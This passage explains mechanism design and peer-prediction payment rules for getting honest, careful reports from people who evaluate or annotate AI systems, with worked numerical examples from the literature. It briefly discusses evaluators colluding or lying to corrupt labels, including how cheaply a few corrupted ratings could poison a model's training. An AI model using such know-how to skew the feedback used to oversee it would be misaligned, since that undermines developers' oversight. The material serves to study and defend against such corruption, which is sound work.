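Even a small chance of honesty is enough to prevent a shared lie from producing a wrong outcome. Suppose everyone plans to tell the same lie, but one particular participant has a 1% chance of being partially honest. Another participant can gamble by naming a different state and a very high number. If the first person turns out to be honest, there are two dissenters and the gambler gets his favorite outcome. If not, he is the only dissenter and the outcome doesn't change. Since the gamble can't leave him worse off, the lie can survive only if nearly everyone is already getting their favorite outcome. Under the no veto power condition, such an outcome counts as right.

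Two participants are harder to manage, because the designer can't tell which of them is lying when they disagree. Dutta and Sen show that some rules remain impossible to implement even if both are partially honest. One is the rule that accepts every outcome where neither participant could be made better off without making the other worse off.

### Mechanisms without a number contest

Economists have long criticized contests won by whoever names the highest number. Participants can always name a higher one, so they may have no best choice, and assuming that they choose well doesn't predict what they will do. Replacing these contests usually requires more honesty or some control over money.

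If everyone is partially honest, Dutta and Sen don't need the contest in some economic settings, such as dividing a stock of goods. When all the reports agree, everyone gets the share that is right for the reported state. If one person disagrees, that person still gets the share implied by the others' reports, and the others get nothing. If the reports differ in any other way, nobody gets anything. A participant's own report never changes what they receive, so a slight preference for truth is enough to make them report honestly. However, one mistaken report can leave everyone else with nothing.

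In two papers from 2008, Hitoshi Matsushima used small fines instead. As Dutta and Sen describe the papers, all participants lose a little utility when they lie, and the designer chooses among lotteries over outcomes. With three or more participants who know the state, the designer can then implement any social choice function, which is a rule that picks one outcome for each state. The second paper reaches a similar result for participants with private information.

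Holden, Kartik and Tercieux found a mechanism that needs only two people in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (2012). Suppose two reviewers know that a system is dangerous, and a sponsor will pay the first reviewer $1,000 if the developer releases it. The developer releases the system only if the first reviewer calls it safe. The second reviewer's report doesn't affect release, but the developer fines the first reviewer $2,000 if the two reports differ. The table shows what the first reviewer earns.

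| First reviewer's report | Second reports "dangerous" | Second reports "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | $0 | −$2,000 |
| Safe | −$1,000 | $1,000 |

The second reviewer can't affect the decision or her own pay, so even the slightest preference for honesty makes the truth her best report. The first reviewer can predict this, and so does best by also reporting "dangerous". This works even if the second reviewer also wants release, so it may solve the problem of sponsored reviewers, which strategyproof rules leave unsolved.

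The developer must be able to punish the first reviewer without affecting the second, which Holden and colleagues call separable punishment. The fine must also exceed whatever the first reviewer could gain by lying. Fines can be small in Matsushima's mechanisms, but the method he builds on may need participants to follow a long chain of reasoning about one another, while here the first reviewer has to reason only one step. The result also disproved a conjecture by Dutta and Sen that a similar condition would not be enough for two people.

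### One honest source

These mechanisms assume that participants already know the state, but evaluators usually have to work to find it out. Chen, Ghavidel and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources*, design payments for people who estimate an unknown number and can improve their accuracy by making more effort. Each person earns

payment = γ − β × (own estimate − another person's measurement)²

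The designer chooses β so that the desired level of effort pays best, and γ so that the expected payment covers its cost.

Suppose evaluators estimate how many failures a system would have in a large test. Before looking, everyone expects about 200, with a standard deviation of 10. A careful check costs an evaluator $4 of effort and gives a measurement with a standard deviation of 5. If the cost of effort rises in proportion to precision, the formulas in the paper give β = 0.25 and γ = 15.25. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to check carefully and report honestly, and each evaluator expects to receive $4, which just covers the effort.

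But there is also a worse one, in which everyone reports 200 without looking. All the differences are then zero, so each person still receives the full $15.25.

One honest source removes the bad equilibrium. If the designer compares every estimate with a measurement from someone known to check carefully and report truthfully, an evaluator who reports 200 without looking expects to lose $16, whatever the other evaluators do. Chen and colleagues prove that each strategic participant then does strictly best by making the effort and reporting honestly, so honest reporting is the only equilibrium.

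The honest source doesn't have to be more accurate than the others. Independent errors in its measurements lower everyone's expected payment by the same amount, and a higher γ makes up for this. A known bias is more harmful. If the honest source always overcounts failures by 20 and the evaluators know this, they earn most by adding 20 to their own estimates.

Unlike Dutta and Sen's designer, Chen and colleagues' designer has to know who the honest person is. A developer could use a trusted employee. To save the employee's time, the developer could have them check a random tenth of the tasks and multiply the payments on those tasks by ten, which would leave the average payment the same. This works only if evaluators don't know in advance which tasks the employee will check and are willing to accept the larger risk.

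### How the assumptions fit a panel of evaluators

Dutta and Sen assume that every participant knows the true state. The panel of ten doesn't fit, because its honest scores range from 3 to 8. If the developer asked these reviewers for the true score, nine of them would almost never agree, so the number contest would decide the release. The assumption is more reasonable when the question has a plain answer that all the reviewers have seen, such as whether a system deleted a file during a test.

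The two-person mechanism can even punish honesty when people know different things. Suppose its first reviewer is the microbiologist who finds that a system gives dangerous help with pathogens, and the second is an honest colleague who can't recognize the danger. She expects him to report "safe", so telling the truth would probably cost her $2,000. Holden and colleagues extend their result to some cases of private information, but only if the designer could work out what each person knows from what all the others know. A panel that includes a specialist for her unique knowledge is unlikely to meet this condition.

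These theorems require only one participant who tells the truth when lying would gain them nothing. The degree of honesty required is modest, since die-roll experiments suggest that many people will give up money to tell the truth. If one person in five is partially honest, a randomly chosen panel of ten includes at least one such person 89% of the time, and a panel of three does so 49% of the time.

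However, reporting the truth usually takes some effort or sacrifice. A preference for honesty that only breaks ties won't make an evaluator spend an hour reading, and a sponsor could overcome it by paying the second reviewer a dollar to report "safe". Social pressure could have the same effect. In Dutta and Sen's mechanism, the honest person may have to contradict everyone else on the panel, and an outsider would think she was the one lying. People who mainly want to look honest might therefore repeat the common lie. Keeping individual reports secret, which makes bribes harder to enforce, would also reduce this pressure.

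The theorem also assumes that honest people agree on what counts as a lie. Dutta and Sen's participants report everyone's preferences, and an honest participant wants the whole report to be true. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2017), in *Treading a fine line*, consider people who feel bound to tell the truth only about some members of the group. They prove that Maskin monotonicity becomes necessary again if there is no member about whom everyone feels bound to tell the truth and any combination of individual preferences is possible.

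Suppose three reviewers each report the whole panel's preferences, and a partially honest reviewer minds lying about her own preferences but not about the other two's. If only the third reviewer's preferences change, the first can repeat her old report without qualms, because the part that is now false concerns someone else. If the first reviewer is the only partially honest one, nobody has a new reason to report the change, and the old outcome remains.

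In an earlier version of the paper, *Partially-honest Nash Implementation with Non-connected Honesty Standards* (2016), Lombardi and Yoshihara suggest that some people can lie a little and still see themselves as honest. A reviewer who rounds a 5 up to a 6 may be one of them. A developer can limit the effect of differences in what reviewers count as honest by asking them all the same specific factual question, such as whether the system gave working instructions in a particular test, rather than for a score or their view of what the others think.

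## Paying for truthful reports that nobody can check

A developer who can't check an evaluator's report can still compare it with other people's reports. Chen and colleagues' payments for estimates did this, but they needed one source that the designer knew to be honest. Peer prediction needs no such source because it scores each evaluator's reports against those of other evaluators. It suits reward-seeking evaluators, because a strategyproof rule gives them no reason to read the answers they are evaluating. It also suits matters of opinion, where gold questions don't work.

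### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule, output agreement, pairs two evaluators and pays both if their reports match. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are unsafe and a careful evaluator classifies any answer correctly 80% of the time. Two careful evaluators agree on 68% of the answers. Two evaluators who call everything safe agree on all of them, so they earn more without reading anything.

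Output agreement pays evaluators for matching a partner's report, which gives careful evaluators a reason to lie even if everyone else is honest. Because unsafe answers are rare, an evaluator who judges one unsafe has only a 31% chance of being right. She expects an honest partner to call it unsafe 38% of the time, so reporting "safe" pays better. Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, note that output agreement gives the wrong incentive whenever someone observes something unlikely. In a safety evaluation, the developer most needs reports of those unlikely observations.

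Output agreement can also fail when good and bad answers are equally common. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, consider evaluators who form a fine-grained impression of quality but may report only "high" or "low". In their example, impressions average 0 and the instructions set the cutoff for "high" at 0.1. Someone with an impression of 0.11 should report "high", but she expects slightly more than half of her possible partners to fall below the cutoff, so "low" pays better. When borderline evaluators switch, the effective cutoff rises and the next group has the same reason to switch, until everyone reports "low". Only a cutoff of exactly 0 avoids this, and even then any small disturbance starts the drift.

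### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, correct the payment by using each evaluator's reports on other tasks:

payment = agreement − (yes₁ × yes₂ + no₁ × no₂)

Agreement is 1 if the two reports match and 0 otherwise. The terms in brackets are the shares of "yes" and "no" in each person's other reports, and they give the rate at which the two would agree by chance. Evaluators who call everything safe always agree, but their chance agreement is also 1, so they earn nothing. The two careful evaluators agree 68% of the time and would agree 61.5% of the time by chance, so they earn 0.68 − 0.615 = 0.065 on average. If safe and unsafe answers were equally common, the same accuracy would earn them 0.18. A developer looking for rare problems therefore has to set a higher rate of pay to make reading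 worthwhile.

Schoenebeck and colleagues use a measure that also covers tasks with more than two possible reports, the total variation mutual information:

MI(X; Y) = ½ × sum over all x and y of |P(x, y) − P(x) × P(y)|

Here X and Y are two evaluators' reports on the same task, and P(x, y) is how often the first reports x while the second reports y. The product P(x) × P(y) is how often that pair would occur if the reports were unrelated.

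Suppose two evaluators each say "yes" half the time and agree on 80% of tasks. If their reports were unrelated, each of the four possible pairs of answers would occur with frequency 0.25. The actual frequencies are 0.40 for each kind of agreement and 0.10 for each kind of disagreement, so each differs from 0.25 by 0.15. The four differences add up to 0.6, and half of that is 0.3.

| First evaluator's reports | Yes, yes | Yes, no | No, yes | No, no | Score |
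|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.30 |
| A random quarter flipped | 32.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 0.15 |
| Always "yes" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All flipped | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 0.30 |

Nobody can raise their score by altering their reports without learning more about the task. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that altering a report can't add information about the other person's report, though it can remove some. Flipping every label leaves the score at 0.3 because anyone who knew about the flip could reverse it, so no information is lost.

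Because of that tie, economists settle for a standard called informed truthfulness, which Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues introduced in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). Honest reporting must be an equilibrium, no other equilibrium may pay more, and any strategy that ignores the task must pay strictly less. Other strategies, such as flipping every answer, may pay the same. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider everyone flipping their answers unnatural and risky, since under their rule a person who flips alone scores −0.3.

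### Evaluators who see things differently

Payments based on mutual information can reward people even when their reports disagree. Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues give the example of students who grade one another's essays. Some grade accurately, some give only the top or bottom grade, and some systematically give good essays bad grades. The researchers' method sorts graders into clusters by how they report, then learns which grades from one cluster tend to go with which grades from another. It can then reward a top grade from an extreme grader when an accurate grader gives the same essay a B. In tests on eight sets of real labels, a few clusters were enough to keep the error low.

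An evaluator with unusual tastes can therefore earn full pay if her tastes relate predictably to other people's. But if she judges answers by something that none of the others notice, her reports are independent of theirs and she scores 0, the same as someone who never reads the answers.

Developers also lose some control over what the labels mean. Frongillo and colleagues find that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule prevents the drift toward identical reports under some conditions, but evaluators often settle on a single cutoff that depends on how their impressions are distributed. If a developer wants "harmful" to cover only serious harm, evaluators may gradually apply the word more widely because that pays better. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for a finer report, such as low, medium or high, and converting it to two categories afterward, which gives the developer more cutoffs to choose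 from.

### What a few sincere evaluators add

Answering at random is still an equilibrium under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, even though it pays nothing, because an evaluator who reads carefully also earns nothing if everyone else answers at random. They prove that this equilibrium disappears if there is any chance that a partner is sincere, working carefully and reporting truthfully. Careful work then has a positive expected payment, while random answers still earn zero. The designer doesn't need to know who the sincere evaluators are.

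The share of sincere evaluators still matters because it determines the cost. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, everyone who reads is right 80% of the time, and the effort of reading an answer is worth 10 cents. If 5% of evaluators are sincere and the rest are idle, someone who starts to read earns 5% of 0.18 points, or 0.009. A point must then be worth at least $11.11 to cover the effort. Once everyone reads, each person earns $2.00 per answer, 20 times the value of their effort. If half the evaluators were sincere, 20 cents per answer would be enough.

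The theorem requires people who both work carefully and report honestly when they have nothing to gain. Sincere evaluators also make it less profitable for the others to all flip their labels than to all report honestly. Without sincere evaluators, the two would pay the same. If 5% are sincere and everyone else flips every label, those who flip earn 10% less than they would if everyone were honest.

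### When some evaluators ignore the money

Adversarial evaluators can corrupt the data and also weaken the incentive for honesty that these payments create. Strategic evaluators who expect strange reports from their partners may decide that honest reports no longer earn them the most. Schoenebeck and colleagues study a crowd in which a share α of the evaluators are adversaries. The others want the highest expected payment and follow the same reporting strategy on every task.

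Their standard is ε-informed truthfulness, which allows a small error ε. Whatever the adversaries do, a mechanism must meet three conditions:

1. If the other strategic evaluators are honest, nobody can gain more than ε by being dishonest.
2. No other combination of strategies pays any strategic evaluator more than ε above what honesty pays.
3. Honesty pays strictly more than reports that ignore the tasks.

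The general framework sets each evaluator's payment to an estimate of the mutual information between their reports and some summary of everyone else's. The estimate must meet two conditions even when some of the data is false. If the strategic evaluators are honest, it can be at most ε₁ below the true information in their honest judgments. Whatever they do, it can be at most ε₂ above that amount. Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that the mechanism is then informed truthful with an error of ε₁ + ε₂. This reduces the incentive problem to a statistical one, so designers can build payment rules from existing robust learning methods and use the same methods to limit the adversaries' effect on the final labels.

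The first mechanism pairs each evaluator with a random peer and pays the mutual information calculated from their reports. For n evaluators, the error is

ε = 4 × (1 + 1/(n − 1)) × α + a term that shrinks as the number of tasks grows

With many evaluators and tasks, the error is about 4α, where α is the fraction of evaluators who are adversaries, so it is 0.2 if 5% are adversaries. In the earlier example, an honest evaluator scored 0.3 and would have lost 0.15 by flipping a random quarter of her labels, so a guarantee with an error of 0.2 is too weak to rule out such carelessness. At 7.5% adversaries, the error equals the whole honest score. More data doesn't reduce this error, because the chance of drawing an adversary as a peer stays the same.

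The second mechanism removes this error by combining evidence from all the peers. To calculate one evaluator's payment, it follows four steps:

1. Divide the tasks at random among the peers, so that each peer has K of them.
2. For each peer, collect the K pairs of reports that the peer and the evaluator gave on those tasks.
3. Estimate how often each pair of reports occurs, using an algorithm that tolerates a small share of entirely false batches.
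4. Calculate the mutual information from this estimate and pay accordingly.

Adversaries can falsify only their own batches, and larger false batches are easier to recognize. The estimation error is proportional to α/√K, so it approaches zero as the number of tasks, K, increases.

However, the proof holds only if α is at most 1/900, or about 0.11%, so a crowd of fewer than 900 people could not include even one adversary. This limit comes from the learning algorithm, and a better algorithm would raise it directly. With 1,000 evaluators, each would have to judge 999 tasks for K to equal 1, and 99,900 for K to equal 100. Schoenebeck and colleagues suggest reducing this workload by applying the rule to a smaller random group and paying the others nothing. The proof also requires every pair of evaluators to be related in the same way, and it compares honesty only with equilibria in which all strategic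 evaluators behave alike.

A third mechanism is for tasks that have a right answer and on which honest evaluators make independent errors. It divides the evaluators into three groups, estimates typical error rates from the first, uses those rates to infer the right answers from the second group's reports, and pays the third group for information about those answers. Nobody's own reports affect the answers used to score them. The mechanism can tolerate at most one adversary per 2,700 evaluators.

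All three mechanisms leave out sincere evaluators, though Schoenebeck and colleagues believe that including them in future work could lead to stronger guarantees. In an honest equilibrium, sincere and strategic evaluators behave alike, so omitting the sincere ones makes little difference. The omission matters if the strategic evaluators are idle, because Dasgupta and Ghosh's result suggests that sincere evaluators could give them a reason to start working.

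### A much higher tolerance for adversaries

Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, prove that a similar payment rule can work with just under half the participants as adversaries. Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data, and here each participant contributes a classifier trained on their own data. The payment compares its labels with those of another participant's classifier. For two categories, honesty is the best choice if the share of adversaries, γ, satisfies

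(1 − γ) / γ > (1 − e*) / (1 − e)

Here e is the sum of an honest classifier's two error rates (how often it misses each category), and e* is the same sum for the best possible classifier. If the honest classifiers are as good as the best one, the right-hand side is 1 and the rule tolerates any share below 50%. If they miss each category 20% of the time and the best one misses each 5%, the limit falls to 40%.

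The limits of 50% and 1/900 differ so much partly because the theorems guarantee different things. Liu and Wei show that honesty is best for a participant who expects the other non-adversaries to be honest. Schoenebeck and colleagues also require that no other equilibrium pays noticeably more than the honest one.

A positive reward for honesty can also be too small to pay for any work. If 40% of partners report the opposite of what an honest person would, an evaluator who would have earned 0.30 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule earns 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.06. The developer would have to pay five times as much per point to cover the same effort. Liu and Wei tested their rule on image classifiers, averaging the scores over 10,000 pictures. A person can't label that many in a short time, so payments to people would average fewer scores and depend more on luck.

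### Charging people who care about the model

Peer prediction assumes that evaluators care about money and effort, not about the trained model. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that do care about the model, such as hospitals that share one fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and a reward for every possible answer. The developer trains the model to maximize the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

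Without payments, truth-telling is usually not a group's best strategy. Suppose a group values some answers more than others but places a positive value on all of them. Sun and colleagues prove that it can always do strictly better by understating the value of its least favorite answer, whatever the other groups report, so truth-telling is strictly dominated. If the group's least favorite answer is already worth zero to it, truth-telling is still usually not optimal. It is always optimal only for a group that values all answers equally.

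Their solution extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss that their presence causes everyone else. The charge is

charge = others' best possible welfare without the group − others' welfare under the chosen model

where both amounts include the training penalty. Suppose two groups with one member each share a model that starts out giving answers A and B equally often. The first group values A at 1 and B at 0.5, and the second has the opposite values. The training penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a weight of 1.

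| First group's report for B | How often the model gives A | Value to the first group | Charge | Value minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 50% | 0.750 | 0.031 | 0.719 |
| 0 | 62% | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.689 |

The lie improves the model for the first group by 0.061 but raises the group's charge by 0.092. Sun and colleagues prove that every group does best by reporting its rewards and size truthfully, whatever the others report. If the developer's version of each reward is off by at most ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its rewards.

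They also simulated the charges with Llama-2 7B, for example with one group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted humorous ones. A group that exaggerated its size or preferences got a model it liked better, but the charge outweighed the gain in every case. The simulation covered two simple kinds of lie and a limited set of models. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes charges based on the same principle.

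Calculating the charges exactly requires training one more model for each group, to find out what the other groups would have had without that group. A developer can instead use models saved during training, which takes almost no extra computation but weakens the guarantee. Stopping the additional training early preserves the guarantee but may make some charges negative.

Charges make sense for customers who buy a shared service, but hired annotators and volunteers are unlikely to accept them. A developer could deduct the charge from a fixed fee paid to each annotator. The fee doesn't depend on the annotator's report, so it leaves their incentives unchanged. But like a strategyproof rule, the charge makes people honest only about what they want, so a company that expects to earn millions from a biased model could pay it.

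### Paying annotators for effort

Hired annotators may not care how the model behaves, so the developer's main problem is getting them to read the answers they label. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that unsupervised annotators will answer at random to save effort, even if they mean no harm. It compares two ways to monitor them, by checking their labels against an expert's or by checking whether they label the same item the same way twice. The second method needs no expert, but an annotator who always picks the longer answer would pass.

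*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) models annotators who compare pairs of answers and choose both how hard to work and whether to report what they find. The model uses the same assumptions about preferences as ordinary reward modeling. The paper defines three goals for a payment rule, which cover incentives for honesty, incentives for effort, and equilibria where annotators know nothing about the answers. Manyika and colleagues propose a rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement and hope to prove that it meets all three goals, but developers can't rely on it until someone does.

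### Cheap signals and occasional checks

Informed truthfulness guarantees that honest work pays best only if evaluators can coordinate on nothing except their considered judgments. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that people can usually see something else without effort, such as an essay's length or formatting. Suppose all evaluators of AI answers pick the longer one. They always agree, and if the longer answer comes first half the time, their reports vary as much as honest ones. The mutual information between two of these evaluators' reports is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the honest pair. Evaluators who don't read the answers therefore earn more than honest ones, and they also save effort.

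Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on evaluators' reports can avoid this in every setting, unless the designer knows in advance how honest reports are distributed. Such a rule can't distinguish the signal the designer wanted from other signals the evaluators share. Several experiments with peer prediction found truthful reporting, but in another, participants colluded on uninformative answers.

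Language models give evaluators a new way to agree without doing the task, since two evaluators who paste in answers from the same chatbot will usually match. Velutharambath and colleagues describe countermeasures, such as disabling copy and paste or showing the task as an image, that reduce this practice but don't stop it. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) extends peer prediction to measure how much human information a set of labels contains beyond what a language model could supply. The method detected low-effort cheating in real datasets, but it does not yet distinguish well between people who let a model do the work and people who use one productively. It also addresses only this one shortcut, and evaluators may find others that the developer hasn't thought of.

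Gao and colleagues recommend comparing some reports with those of a trusted evaluator. One option is to use peer prediction for the reports that nobody checks, and another is to pay a fixed amount for them. They prove that the fixed amount needs no more checks than any of the peer-prediction rules they examined, and it gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty is then best whatever the other evaluators do. The required share of checks is

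share checked = cost of effort / extra reward that effort earns when checked

Suppose reading costs 10 cents of effort and a checked report earns $2 if it matches the trusted evaluator's. Readers match 80% of the time, and people who pick the longer answer match 55%. Reading therefore earns an extra 50 cents on average when a report is checked, so the developer must check at least 20% of the reports to make up for the effort.

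Suppose the developer uses peer prediction to pay for unchecked reports, at $2 times the agreement beyond chance. Evaluators who all pick the longer answer earn $1.00 for each unchecked report, while honest ones earn $0.60. The developer would have to check about 56% of the reports to make honest work the better-paid equilibrium. Peer prediction makes things worse here because it pays evaluators to agree with each other even when they aren't reading the answers.

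Dasgupta and Ghosh, by contrast, consider spot checks too wasteful at the scale needed. The disagreement depends partly on how large a reward the developer can attach to each check. If a match earned $20 instead of $2, checking 2% of reports would be enough. Gao and colleagues have peer grading in mind, where marks cost the teacher nothing, and describe a system of this kind that worked well in a large class over three years.

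On questions of preference, spot checks show only whether people share the trusted evaluator's tastes. Peer prediction doesn't require a trusted evaluator, but it can't distinguish a preference from a shared reaction to the wording of a question. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent ratings lean in particular directions. If two annotators are swayed in the same way, their reports will be correlated, and the payment rule will reward that correlation.

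Many peer-prediction guarantees also assume that all participants start with the same beliefs about the tasks. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, calls this assumption the biggest barrier to practical use. It proves that a large and varied pool of participants can take the place of shared beliefs. Developers can assemble such a pool more easily from models than from people.

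### What payment cannot buy

An evaluator with an agenda weighs the lost pay against the value of the result, and the lost pay is often small. Suppose a point of mutual information is worth $1, so honest work earns 30 cents per comparison. If someone lies on one topic that makes up 5% of the comparisons, they agree with honest partners 77% of the time instead of 80%. Their average pay falls to 27 cents per comparison, so each lie costs them 60 cents. The 100 corrupted ratings that Hillel and colleagues used to teach a model false financial news would therefore cost $60. Many companies would pay that to change what a popular model recommends. The cost is even lower if the liars are often paired with one another.

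Payment may also change the behavior of people who were already sincere. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 questions from an IQ test. Students who received only a fixed fee answered about 28 correctly. Those who also received a tiny sum for each correct answer did worse, averaging about 23, while those who received a larger sum did better, averaging about 34. In *A Fine Is a Price*, the same economists studied day-care centers that began to fine parents for picking up their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine, perhaps because parents had come to see lateness as something they could buy.

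Neither experiment tested whether payment makes people less truthful, and neither involved evaluators of AI. Abeler and colleagues found that higher stakes hardly changed how much people lied about die rolls that only they could see, which suggests that money alone doesn't make people dishonest. But under peer prediction, evaluators also learn that their pay depends on other people's answers. A sincere evaluator who loses money each time she reports an unusual problem may start to guess what the others will say. If evaluators can predict each other's answers from something easy to see, such as a response's length, the developer's payments could lead careful volunteers to stop reading the responses.

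A developer can test for this before changing everyone's pay. It could randomly assign some evaluators to a fixed fee and others to a peer-prediction payment, then have experts judge a sample of each group's work. The sample should include rare problems and answers whose length or style is misleading, because in those cases the judgment evaluators agree on is most likely to differ from the one careful work would produce.
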